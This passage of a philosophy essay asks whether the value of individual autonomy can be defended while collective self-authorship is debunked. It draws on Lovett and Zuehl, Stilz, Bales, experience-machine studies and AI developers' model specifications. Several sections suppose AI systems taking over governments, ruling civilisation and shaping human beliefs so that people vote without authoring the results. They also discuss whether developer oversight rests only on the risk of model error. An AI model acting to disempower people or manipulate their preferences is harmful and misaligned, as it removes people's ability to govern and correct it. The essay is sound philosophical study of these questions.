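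The philosophers looking for independent support for autonomy may not be typical either. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's observation about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked. Most philosophers agree that the thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters, but many undergraduates are unconvinced, and few of those become philosophers. Because philosophy rewards thinking for oneself, it may similarly select for people who find arguments for autonomy attractive.

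The number of arguments for individual autonomy, or of philosophers who accept them, should therefore count for less than it seems to, though any sound argument among them is still sound.

### A value suited to a certain kind of society

So far, it has seemed that only individual autonomy might have extra support, but the belief in its value may also have an extra cause to explain away. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz ties the value of personal autonomy to industrial societies in which technology changes quickly and people move freely between jobs. Where marriage, work and home all depend on individual choice, a person can prosper only by being good at choosing.

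The critic can turn this into a second debunking argument. A society that needs self-directed workers and spouses will teach its children that running one's own life is precious, whether or not it has final value. If so, people who grew up there should trust their feeling about Marta less, even if the need for control played no part in producing it. They might also trust the arguments less, since the same upbringing may have made Mill's premises seem obvious.

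Mill's testimony fits this suggestion. In 1859 he complained that common ways of thinking hardly recognised any intrinsic worth in individual spontaneity. If a universal need for control were enough to produce the belief in individual autonomy, that belief should have been more common in his time. Something about later societies must have helped it spread, either prejudice or good arguments such as Mill's.

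The belief in collective self-authorship may have local origins too. Korsgaard thinks the Enlightenment made a person's relation to humanity itself their moral identity, which had earlier been their soul in the eyes of God or their reputation among the people who knew them. Someone who had never thought of themselves primarily as a member of humanity would be unlikely to mind who wrote its history. So the critic can't use local origins against individual autonomy while assuming that the collective value has none.

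Raz doesn't regard autonomy as an illusion. It could be a real part of living well for anyone whose society depends on individual choice, just as being able to read is valuable to people who have books, even though it would be worth little where there was nothing to read. This would help Marta, who lives in such a society and lacks something that it makes important. It would also make autonomy's value conditional on the kind of society people live in. If AI systems gradually built a civilisation in which people no longer found work or partners by choosing them, then on Raz's account Marta's descendants would have much less reason to miss what she lacks.

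## Sparing individual autonomy because a person differs from humanity

Even if the arguments of Mill, Korsgaard and Groll all fail, a critic could use differences between a person and humanity to keep individual autonomy and reject collective self-authorship. For example, if Marta chose to become a nurse, she would work the night shifts herself. But when governments decide how to regulate a new technology, some of the people who live with the result voted against it, some live in countries that had no say, and most have not been born yet.

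### Whether humanity can act

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have beliefs, have goals, or something like them in each case, and be able to act to bring the world into line with its goals. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright meets all three, and List and Pettit think that a court or a company can too. The difficulty for a group is keeping its judgments consistent, which majority voting doesn't guarantee.

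Suppose humanity consisted of three equal blocs that had to decide whether to settle Mars. All three agree that humanity should go if and only if settlement would be both safe and affordable.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but a majority thinks settlement is safe, a majority thinks it is affordable, and a majority still votes against going. To act as one agent, the blocs need a rule for such cases. They could vote only on safety and cost and accept whatever follows. Humanity would then go to Mars even though two of the three blocs oppose going. The rule would also give people a reason to lie, since Bloc B could stop the mission by pretending to think it unsafe.

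Humanity has no such rule, and it lacks much else that a group agent needs. Pettit (2023), who counts states as group agents, lists five elements of group agency: flexible purposes, members' acquiescence, authorizing a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Humanity has at most a little of the first. Governments cooperated to eradicate smallpox and to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, but they agreed on each project separately, and no institution could then direct humanity to a new purpose. The United Nations General Assembly speaks for governments, which can ignore most of its resolutions. Since nobody has the authority to speak for humanity, it cannot make commitments.

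Humanity is therefore not a group agent now, though a world government might make it one. But this probably wouldn't give defenders what they want. Lovett and Zuehl reject the view that democracy is valuable because it makes a corporate agent, "The People", autonomous. By hypothesis, that agent's will is distinct from its members' wills, so it is hard to see why its autonomy should matter to any of them. In the Mars example, the group gets its way even though most of its members don't. A better defence of collective self-authorship would explain what individuals gain from it.

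### One voice among eight billion

Kolodny's *Rule Over None I* contains a well-known reason to think that citizens get almost nothing from collective self-rule. As Lovett and Zuehl present the objection, a person who runs their own life controls whom they marry and what work they do, whereas a citizen of a democracy has only a say in what the state does. Having a say is not the same as having control, so collective self-rule can't be valuable in the way that individual autonomy is.

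The numbers are worse for humanity than for any state. Suppose all eight billion people could vote yes or no on some plan for the future. One person's vote changes the result only if the others are tied. If each of the others tossed a fair coin, the chance of a tie would be about

√(2 ÷ (π × 8,000,000,000)) ≈ 0.0000089,

or 1 in 112,000. That is much better than 1 in 8 billion, but it depends on the coins being perfectly fair. If each coin came up "yes" 51 per cent of the time, the expected majority would be 160 million votes, and the chance of a tie would be a decimal point followed by roughly 695,000 zeros.

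In practice, nobody knows exactly how likely others are to vote yes. Suppose the share voting yes is equally likely to be anything from 45 to 55 per cent. There are then 800 million possible totals, only one of which is a tie, so each person's chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 800 million. AI rule would reduce this chance to zero, and that loss seems too small to matter.

But this reasoning would also make national self-rule nearly worthless. On the same assumption, a voter in a country of 300 million has a 1 in 30 million chance of deciding the result. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, imagines France annexing Libya and giving Libyans full voting rights. Each Libyan would then vote alongside 72 million others instead of 6 million. This would hardly change anyone's power over the result, because that power is minuscule in any large democracy. Most people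 would still object to the annexation. Either they are mistaken, or people can lose self-rule without losing much individual influence.

### Authors who share an intention

Lovett and Zuehl think that authorship doesn't always require individual control. Two people who decide together to paint their house blue are joint authors of its colour, though neither of them decided it alone. On their account, which they base on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, people share an intention to do something when:

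1. each of them aims at their doing it together;
2. each has a plan for contributing, and these plans are compatible; and
3. most of them would carry out their part if, and only if, they thought enough of the others would do theirs.

People jointly author a result if their shared intention brings it about in the normal way. The intention must also be authentic, and they must have had decent alternatives. Many accounts also require everyone to know that the others share the intention, and to know that the others know this too, but Lovett and Zuehl think this is too demanding for large groups.

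Lovett and Zuehl reply that the objection about influence wrongly assumes that how fully someone authors a policy depends on how much they individually influenced it. Suppose that millions of Americans shared an intention to create Social Security and elected Franklin Roosevelt to do it. According to Lovett and Zuehl, their authorship depends on how much the *shared* intention influenced the policy, and it had so much influence partly because so many people shared it. Each person needs some individual influence, but any amount above zero is enough, just as every atom in a thrown brick helps to break the window. In principle, then, eight billion people could be joint authors as fully as two can.

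This answer seems to imply that Marta would lose nothing if the whole country voted on whom she married, as long as she had a vote. Lovett and Zuehl reply that she would often be on the losing side, that even when she won she could easily have lost, and that people want secure authorship of their own lives. That explains much of what is wrong with the vote, but probably not everything. Even if Marta's fellow citizens were certain to vote for whomever she preferred, most people would still say that her marriage was none of their business. In a footnote, Lovett and Zuehl allow that something further may be wrong with other people authoring one's personal affairs. A critic could build on this and argue that running one's own life is valuable partly because nobody else gets a vote, which can't be part of the value of joint authorship.

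The account is also hard to extend from a state to the whole species. Few people aim at anything that humanity is to do together, and nobody intended many of the changes that have shaped it most, such as farming and industrialisation. To be joint authors, people also need alternatives they can coordinate on. Lovett and Zuehl deny that the labourers who built the pyramids jointly authored them, because anyone who tried to organise something else would have been executed. Humanity often faces a milder version of this problem. For example, every country might prefer a slower arms race but be unable to slow down alone.

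Disagreement makes collective self-authorship even harder for humanity. Lovett and Zuehl accept that only people on the winning side author the details of a policy, and that larger communities tend to disagree more. They think the losers can still author its general character. Britons who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may all share an intention that it exist. It is hard to name many institutions that most of humanity supports in this way.

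Humanity so far has little joint authorship to lose, but it could still lose the chance of having more. Similarly, an infant can't run her own life, but people would object to a guardian who made sure she never could.

An AI system might try to preserve joint authorship by finding out what people jointly want and bringing it about. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that people express their intentions when a third party constantly arranges the world to fulfil them. They also discuss a small society whose elders make all the decisions but would lose power if they lost public support. Its members author this arrangement, but not the elders' decisions. People who could dismiss their AI rulers at any time would have the same limited authorship, but in the imagined future they can't dismiss them.

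### What the authors would have to know

Even citizens with working institutions may author little. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, argues that autonomous choice requires knowing what the options involve. A graduate choosing between banking and philosophy may know only that one has something to do with money and the other with books, so she can pick one, but not very autonomously. Voters are often in her position. In 1954, most Americans could not name a single branch of their government. Larry Bartels estimated how likely each voter in the American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 would have been to support each candidate if fully informed. Actual votes differed from these estimates by about ten percentage points on average, while random votes would have differed by twenty.

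Autonomous choice also requires some independence from other people's influence. Before the 2000 presidential debates, about 70 per cent of Americans supported letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Al Gore opposed this, and almost all of his strongest supporters who learned his position adopted it. In another study, state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them on an issue. Stating a position was enough to change opinions, and adding more arguments made no difference. Lovett thinks that such influence works mainly by exploiting people's wish to see their own side in a good light, and that it makes their choices less autonomous.

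Lovett is inclined to believe this unflattering picture of citizens, and concludes that it weakens one of the main reasons for not handing power to experts, because people who have little democratic autonomy can't lose much of it. The same goes for handing power to AI systems, especially power over the distant future, since voters know even less about that than they do about their government.

Ignorance and outside influence do not distinguish humanity from Marta as clearly as the critic needs, because individuals also choose careers and spouses in ignorance and under the influence of parents and advertisers. Lovett holds that ignorance reduces autonomy by degrees, so joint authorship may only be rarer or weaker than individual authorship.

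Good AI advisers might make voters much better informed, but that would create another problem. Lovett imagines a rhetorician who could convince you of anything and happens to give you good reasons to eat your greens. He thinks this impairs your autonomy, because the rhetorician could just as easily have convinced you of something false. Bales points out that AI systems could similarly influence civilisation by shaping what people believe and prefer, so humans might cast every vote without authoring the result.

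### Why a people's self-rule might matter to its members

Stilz gives individuals a different stake in self-rule, one that doesn't require much political knowledge. People are "takers" who benefit from good institutions, but they are also "makers" who want to see their institutions as something they created together. Stilz uses this to explain what is wrong with benevolent colonial rule, and why the annexed Libyans would have a complaint even if France governed them justly and let them vote, because they would be taking part in a political community they had never agreed to join.

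As a comparison, Stilz says she values her university although she can't name all the deans, and would be upset if it merged with another, even if her job stayed the same. Citizens can likewise care about a shared project without following the news, but some don't care. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to his government to a relationship with a life insurance company. Someone like that would lose nothing as a maker if an equally just foreign power took over.

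On this view, a person has an interest in their community's self-determination when three conditions hold: the community has established political cooperation through institutions, or at least through something like a broadly representative independence movement; this cooperation can support institutions that protect everyone's basic rights; and most members freely affirm the cooperation.

Humanity fails the first condition. Stilz holds that a group becomes a people only after its members have cooperated through institutions, so Brazilians are a people but humanity is not yet one. If AI systems took over every government on earth, they would wrong the Brazilians, the Indians and nearly two hundred other peoples, but they would not wrong humanity as a further people. This view supports many objections to AI rule without supporting humanity's self-authorship. It also provides no objection to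 AI systems that left every country's institutions alone and decided only matters that no country had ever decided.

People might come to accept AI rule. American plantation owners overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later, but more than nine in ten voters eventually approved statehood. Stilz thinks this kind of acceptance removes the reason to restore independence. AI rule may be different because citizens make their state by obeying its laws, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with officials. If AI systems could run everything without that help, people could approve of their institutions without having made them.

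Other philosophers doubt that Stilz has a stable definition of a people. Miller argues that such theories risk becoming nationalist if they define a people by its culture, and voluntarist if they define it by its members' affirmation. Both definitions are awkward when applied to humanity. Defining it by culture would turn being human into a kind of nationality, while defining it by affirmation would exclude humans who don't care about humanity's future and might include AI systems that do.

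In a related criticism, *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021) argues that Stilz gives inconsistent weight to people's desire not to share a political community with some other group. Much opposition to AI rule may rest on a similar desire not to share politics with machines, so defenders need to know when such a desire counts. *Justifying Self-Determination* would look instead at whether institutions injure the civic standing of a group's members. The complaint would then depend less on how people feel, but it would be more about standing than authorship.

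### The unborn, the outvoted and the overruled

A woman who starts medical school at twenty commits her forty-year-old self to a lot, but she made that choice herself. People who settle the long-term future mostly commit others. If about 130 million babies are born every year for the next thousand years, today's eight billion people will be only 6 per cent of everyone alive during that time. If they planned the whole period in advance, the other 94 per cent would not be governing themselves.

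Lovett imagines a brilliant founder who writes a detailed constitution that nobody can change. Citizens do better by following it than they would by deciding for themselves, but Lovett thinks they lose something important. A permanent plan made by people alive today would impose the same loss on later generations, and it would matter little that the planners were human.

Defenders should therefore think of collective self-authorship as a relay, in which each generation runs its own affairs and leaves the next one free to do the same. Some intentions might still span generations. Medieval masons began cathedrals they would never see finished, because they expected others to carry on. The masons could meet a version of Lovett and Zuehl's conditions, but they couldn't adjust their plans when their grandchildren changed the design. On the relay view, the worst feature of the imagined AI future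 is that nobody can reverse its decisions, and the same would be true of a human constitution that nobody could amend.

Many living people do not share in collective self-authorship either. Lovett and Zuehl accept that persistent minorities enjoy relatively little of the value of self-government, and children and the subjects of dictators have even less of a say. Such people may reasonably wonder what they would lose if AI systems replaced the humans who now decide for them.

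It might also become unclear who belongs to the "we" that should be deciding. Bales describes a society of humans and AI systems in which the AI systems have most of the control. If the AI systems had moral status and owed their greater influence to their greater numbers, it might be fair for humans to have so little control. But Bales adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such a society.

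Collective self-rule can also conflict with individual autonomy. States have conscripted soldiers and limited how many children people may have. If humanity steered its own development, it would probably have to stop some people from building dangerous machines or altering their children's genes. Such conflicts don't show that either value is an illusion. One person's autonomy can also limit another's, as when a man refuses to marry Marta. Stilz holds that self-determination counts only if institutions protect basic rights. Defenders who value collective self-rule as a *form* of individual autonomy have an extra reason to accept this limit, since humanity could otherwise vote away the individual autonomy that, in their view, makes its self-rule valuable.

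### Losing power as persons and as a species

Someone who gives up collective self-authorship for these reasons can still object to most of what people fear from an AI takeover. Bales distinguishes three losses of power, and two of them, domination and incapacitation, happen to individual people. If AI systems forced Marta to work for them, or took the resources she needed to build a decent life, she could complain on her own behalf.

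Only disenfranchisement concerns humanity's influence as a species. Bales connects it with the loss of "power-with", people's ability to act together for shared ends. Joint authorship requires something close to this ability. But disenfranchisement also covers a case in which humans keep control of the Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. Humans would flourish on Earth but have no say in the rest of civilisation. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.

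Lovett and Zuehl's view suggests that humanity would lose little *self*-authorship if it governed only the Earth. They think deciding California's policies matters more to Californians than deciding those of Massachusetts. By the same standard, people who governed the Earth would still run their own affairs. A defender of collective self-authorship can therefore object to losing control of human affairs without claiming that humans should control everything.

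### If one value derives from the other

Extended to humanity, Lovett and Zuehl's derivation of collective self-rule from individual autonomy would go as follows:

1. It is valuable for a person's affairs to express that person's will.
2. A will that people share belongs to each of them.
3. So it is valuable for a person's affairs to express a will that they share.
4. Humanity's future is among each person's affairs, and it can express a will that they share with everyone else.
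5. So it is valuable for humanity's future to express that shared will.

Lovett and Zuehl defend the first three steps, but extending the argument from a state to the species requires the fourth. As with the blades of grass, debunking the first belief, here step 1, would also remove this support for the collective value. But a fault in step 2 or step 4 would not affect Marta's autonomy.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone is 90 per cent confident of step 1 and gives the other steps a 40 per cent chance of holding if step 1 is true. The argument then gives them 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent confidence in its conclusion. If debunking reduces their confidence in step 1 to 50 per cent, their confidence in the conclusion falls to 20 per cent, and Marta's autonomy loses support too. If they instead learn that step 4 is false, the argument no longer supports the collective value, but they are still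 90 per cent confident about Marta's autonomy.

James Wilson offers another derivation in *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy*. People affect one another's autonomy by shaping the circumstances in which others choose and what others are responsible for. When everyone does this continuously through shared institutions, each person has an equal claim to authority over the terms of those institutions. Because this argument doesn't need a shared intention, and the world economy shapes nearly everybody's choices, it may extend more easily to everyone alive today. But it doesn't obviously give anyone a claim over the institutions of the year 3000, which will shape other people's choices.

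### What the causal story could add

Most of these differences are direct objections to collective self-authorship. If humanity can't form intentions, or if one generation can't author the lives of the next hundred, then the belief is flawed whatever causes people to hold it. A critic who relies on these objections doesn't need the causal story about control or status. To present them as a defence of selective *debunking*, the critic has to show that the causal story gives an additional reason to doubt the belief.

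A need for control could help explain why someone who accepts all the objections might still feel that a country loses something when it replaces its legislature with a perfect algorithm. That feeling would normally be some reason to doubt the objections, but it would be a weaker reason if a need for control produced it. The same applies to some of the evidence for the other side. Stilz expects that most citizens would protest if a benevolent foreign power annexed their country, and takes this to show that they value their shared political project. But a need for control or a dislike of ranking below others would also lead them to protest.

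The critic could also use the difference in influence to attack the parity premise. When Marta's need for control leads her to choose her own career, she gains real control, but when it leads her to want humanity in charge, she gains only a 1 in 800 million chance of settling the matter. Her need may therefore guide her well in the first case and mislead her in the second, as thirst misleads a hiker who walks towards a mirage. On this account, people value humanity's self-rule because they confuse "we decide" with "I decide". That would debunk the collective value but not the individual one, and the argument would depend on the causal story.

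But there is still little evidence that a need for control produces the belief about humanity. Lovett and Zuehl would also deny that there is any confusion, since they think what we decide together can be partly each person's own work. Researchers could test the critic's suggestion by showing people how small their own say would be. If people's attachment to human self-rule then weakened, the confusion was probably helping to sustain it. If it didn't weaken, they probably value something other than personal control, and the critic would need a different cause.

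## What follows if both values lose their support

A critic who can't separate the two values may accept the parity premise and give up both. Several writers would lose little by doing so, because they rejected or played down the value of autonomy without relying on the psychology of control. Defenders of collective self-authorship nevertheless tend to assume that nobody would give up both values.

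### Writers who do without autonomy

The behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that genes and surroundings produce everything people do. In his view, people credit an inner chooser with whatever behaviour they can't yet explain, so they have less to credit to it as science explains more. Skinner thought that people who fight for freedom are mostly escaping threats and punishments. They seldom resist control through rewards, because it doesn't feel like control. Since he believed that something always controls people, he wanted to ask which kinds of control have good results. Marta's guardian, who makes her happy without threatening her, would rate fairly well by that standard.

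The usual reply is that having causes is different from being under somebody else's control. If Marta decided to become a nurse, her upbringing would be among the causes, but the decision could still be her response to reasons she cares about. Authorship in Raz's sense requires only that a person's choices help shape their life, and choices can do that even if they have causes. Noam Chomsky, who reviewed the book in 1971, also objected that the science Skinner appealed to fell far short of supporting such broad claims.

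Skinner gave up the individual value and kept something like the collective one. He hoped people would deliberately redesign their culture, and he described cultural evolution as a huge exercise in self-control. But he valued this redesign because he wanted the culture to survive, so he would have had little reason to object if AI systems ensured its survival instead.

The philosopher Sarah Conly relies on more recent psychology. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends. Many smokers, for example, want a long life but underestimate their own risk or keep putting off quitting. Conly therefore thinks governments may force people to do what serves their own goals if the measure works and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and she would ban cigarettes. She thinks people overrate autonomy because they overrate their own rationality.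 Someone could accept this claim about how much autonomy matters and still give autonomy a little final value.

Some of Conly's critics reply that officials have the same biases as everyone else, or that a smoker may understand the risk and still prefer to smoke. She can answer them by supporting only measures that demonstrably serve people's own aims. She will find it harder to answer Groll and Fox, who object that some decisions belong to a person even if they decide badly. To dismiss this objection, she needs a reason to distrust the conviction behind it, and the debunking argument might provide one.

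Hedonists go further than Conly and hold that only pleasure makes a life better in itself, and only pain makes it worse. Their best argument is that it's hard to see how something could be good for Marta if it never affected how her life felt to her. They can also explain why freedom seems so valuable, since people usually enjoy choosing and resent interference. The standard reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine.

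### Who would plug in

Someone in Nozick's machine would float in a tank while feeling that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they wouldn't plug in for life. If only feelings mattered, they would be turning down a better life, so something else seems to matter too.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that many people care about reality for its own sake to the conclusion that reality has value of its own. The inference fails if something else better explains why people refuse to plug into the machine. The main candidate is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are.

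The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to decide whether to unplug. He told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

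In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) kept the original direction but tried to remove the distractions. First-year students read about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there, then said which life would be best for him from then on. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017), an earlier paper by Cosker-Rowland, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In a later pair of surveys, reported in *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asked Americans about entering a machine themselves. One group also read that all their friends and relatives had already entered their own machines.

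| Study | The choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Unplug, real life unknown | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard | Unplug, real life in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Unplug, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | For Boris, machine more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland | For Boris, equal happiness | 81 | 90% |
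| Weijers (2019) | For oneself, machine more enjoyable | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers (2019) | The same, with friends and family plugged in | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they have been experiencing, real or not. But his groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 30 to 70 per cent. Status quo bias also doesn't seem to fully explain the results. If people cared only about keeping things as they were, nearly everyone should have stayed in the machine, but about half of those who knew nothing about their real life chose to leave it.

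A crude calculation can separate status quo bias from the preference for reality. In Weijers's test of the original machine, 66 people chose reality and 13 chose the machine, odds of about 5.1 to 1. In De Brigard's version with no information, the odds for reality were about 1.2 to 1. If the status quo multiplies the odds of whichever option it favours by the same factor in both cases, multiplying the two odds together cancels that factor. The square root of the product then gives the odds without status quo bias, about 2.4 to 1, which means 71 per cent would choose reality. The exact number means little because the two groups of students answered different questions, but it suggests that status quo bias could explain a good part of the preference for reality, though not all of it.

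Weijers divides the difference between the original machine and the Boris story into three steps. Removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story accounts for 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger accounts for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality accounts for another 12. Only the last step is aimed purely at the status quo. Some refusals also came from people who weren't answering the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who rejected the original machine in Weijers's study resisted one of the scenario's assumptions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

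Rowland's result seems to restore Nozick's argument, since nine in ten people preferred reality when happiness was equal. One objection is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But they explained their choices, and of the 73 who chose reality, most said that reality mattered in itself and only one said that it made no difference.

A better objection is that people could choose reality without giving up any happiness. Anyone who thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that reality matters should then choose it, so someone nearly convinced of hedonism would make the same choice as someone who firmly rejects it. The result is therefore evidence that people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much. De Brigard's prison case suggests that most would give it up to avoid misery.

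The philosopher Basil Smith proposed another explanation, that people don't want to lose particular friends and places. Not wanting to lose them isn't obviously a bias. The two later surveys support Smith, since the share of people choosing reality was 26 percentage points lower once everyone they loved was in a machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends an explanation based on psychological biases and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

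### From reality to authorship

These studies are about contact with reality, which Marta has, since her friends and her job are real. Someone could refuse the machine because they love their children and still not care who chose their career. Someone who decides to stay in De Brigard's machine may want to keep a life they believe they shaped through their own decisions. Their choice to stay is a reason to doubt that they care much about reality, but not a reason to doubt that they care about authorship.

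An accidental comparison between two versions of Weijers's Boris study comes closer. The 2011 version said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while the later version said that it only felt as if they did. In the 2011 version, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) recommended the machine, compared with 54.5 per cent in the later one. This six-point difference could easily be chance, and it should have been larger if students had cared a great deal about real autonomy. But the students answered in different years, and the change was one phrase in a long story that many of them may have read quickly.

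Researchers could test authorship directly by adapting De Brigard's method. One group could imagine learning that a kind and skilful guardian had secretly arranged their careers and friendships since childhood, then say whether they would now take over. Another group could imagine learning that benevolent aliens had always steered history, then say whether humanity should take over. If people wanted self-rule only when they thought they already had it, status quo bias would be a good explanation of both beliefs. If they would take over their own lives but leave history to the aliens, the critic would have evidence for sparing individual autonomy alone.

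The experience-machine studies so far are a reason to be less confident in arguments that begin with "nearly everyone would refuse". Hedonists can use the studies to answer Nozick, but the studies don't show that hedonism is true, and they barely test the belief in authorship.

### Is welfare any safer?

Someone who gives up authorship will probably fall back on welfare. But as Kahane pointed out against the utilitarians, "pain is bad" is among the easiest moral beliefs to explain by evolution. If a cause that doesn't track the truth is enough to discredit belief in the value of autonomy, it may also discredit belief in the value of welfare.

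Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, reply that this matters less in practice than it seems. A debunking argument should never reduce confidence in an ethical view to zero, partly because the argument might be unsound. People therefore have to act under uncertainty. Mogensen and MacAskill recommend asking how strongly each moral theory favours each option, weighting the answers by one's confidence in the theories, and choosing the option with the highest total.

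In their example, a villain offers someone the chance to electrocute one person, which will save two others from electrocution. She is 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism, which favours accepting by 25 points to 5. She is 30 per cent confident in a theory of rights, which favours refusing by the same margin. If pain doesn't matter, both theories give each option 15. The totals then depend on how confident she is that pain is bad:

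| Confidence that pain is bad | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 30% | 16.20 | 13.80 |
| 1% | 15.04 | 14.96 |

Accepting is always the better choice, because the possibility that pain doesn't matter gives her no reason to prefer either option. Mogensen and MacAskill make a similar point about losing confidence in utilitarianism. If utilitarianism's rivals are closer to our evolved feelings, debunking should weaken them more, and a theory on which nothing matters gives no reason to choose one option over another.

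This shows only that a person can go on acting as if pain is bad. It does not restore anyone's justification for believing that it is. The method also requires a common scale for comparing moral theories, which some philosophers think is impossible. However, Mogensen and MacAskill get the same result here from a voting rule that uses only each theory's ranking of the options.

They also describe an exception that matters for autonomy. A theory of rights might forbid electrocuting someone without consent even if it doesn't hurt. If pain doesn't matter, refusing to electrocute is still the better option under that theory, while utilitarianism ranks the two options equally. With the figures they choose, refusing becomes the best option once the person deciding is 90 per cent confident that pain doesn't matter, by 15.95 to 14.05.

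Defenders of autonomy can use the same reasoning. Suppose two arrangements would make Marta equally happy, but she makes her own choices in only one of them. Someone who has lost most of their confidence in autonomy still has a reason to prefer the arrangement in which she chooses, and no welfare reason to prefer the other. Likewise, if two futures were equally good in every other respect, someone with even a faint belief in collective self-authorship would have a reason to prefer the one that humanity shaped.

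Debunking can change what someone should do when welfare and authorship conflict. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guardian would add 10 units of welfare to Marta's life, and that losing authorship would take away 20 units of value if authorship has final value. Someone certain that welfare has final value and 80 per cent confident that authorship does would expect a loss of 16 and reject the guardian. If debunking cut their confidence in authorship to 30 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 6, and they should accept. But if it also halved their confidence in welfare, the expected gain would fall to 5, and they should reject the guardian again. A critic who debunks only authorship can therefore reach a practical conclusion that a critic who debunks both values might not.

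### What liberal ethics would lose

Most liberal protections would survive, at least for now, because they are useful. Mill's practical arguments give even someone who cares only about welfare good reasons to support free speech, free choice of work and an end to forced marriage. But these reasons depend on the facts, and they no longer apply where interference reliably makes people better off.

Compulsory seat belts are an example. When Britain required drivers and front-seat passengers to wear them in 1983, the share who did so rose from about 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and the number of drivers killed or seriously injured fell by roughly a fifth. Some critics argued that belted drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. This is a disagreement about results, and someone who cares only about welfare can settle it by counting casualties and will have no objection to the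 law if it does more good than harm. Someone who gives autonomy final value can also support the law, while thinking that it overrides something that matters, though not very much.

The difference grows when the decision is central to a person's life. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion even when they will probably die without it. Suppose a surgeon could give one secretly while the patient was under anaesthetic. The patient would live and never find out. Someone who defends autonomy only as useful can say that hospitals couldn't keep such a practice secret and that patients would stop trusting doctors. That is a good reason to forbid the practice, but it makes the patient's right depend on how well hospitals keep secrets. Most liberals think the surgeon would wrong the patient even if nobody ever found out.

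A right to refuse could also be justified on grounds other than usefulness. Groll's right to have one's good left in one's own hands doesn't obviously require authorship to have final value. But if people believe in that right only because they hate losing control, the critic will want to debunk it as well. Without that right or either value, the surgeon would have no reason to stop except the risk of discovery.

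### What AI developers promise

AI developers have to decide how their models should treat users who make bad choices. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the company's rules for model behaviour, describes balancing "user autonomy" against precautions to avoid helping with harm or abuse. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". The same passage includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used".

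None of this requires autonomy to have final value. Manipulation usually harms its targets, who would stop trusting a model that manipulated them. A model also has little information about the person it is talking to, so overruling them would often be a mistake. Civic participation helps societies notice their errors. Even the sentence about humanity could be justified by the worry that AI systems will have bad aims or poor judgement.

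To find out which reason OpenAI relies on, one could hold the results fixed, as Lovett and Zuehl do, and ask whether OpenAI would still want humanity in control if a future model were known to govern better than people. A commitment based on the risk of model error would weaken as the models improved, but one based on final value or on a right would not.

The passage protects collective control as well as individual choice, but only control over AI, which is narrower than control over the future. If AI systems ran civilisation, keeping control of how people use them would come close to keeping control of civilisation. But "humanity" could mean a single government or company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* partly excludes that reading by rejecting AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". This comes closer to joint authorship than merely requiring that some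 human be in charge.

In January 2026, Anthropic announced a new constitution for its model Claude. The company explained that it generally preferred good judgement to rigid rules, but kept "hard constraints" for some high-stakes behaviours. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

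This comes closer to treating autonomy as a value in its own right, because it weighs autonomy against welfare. Yet someone who accepted the parity premise could keep nearly all of it, because adults who ask for help have consented to the risk, probably know their circumstances better than Claude does, and would stop asking if it lectured them. These reasons are strong now, but they would be much weaker for a system that had known Marta for thirty years and was almost never wrong about her.

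On the collective side, the constitution gives high priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI. The simplest reason is again the risk of error, since training may go wrong without anyone noticing. Oversight by a developer also isn't the same as humanity making its own choices. It could preserve people's chance to make those choices, but the developer could equally use it to carry out its own plans.

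### A good future without humans in charge

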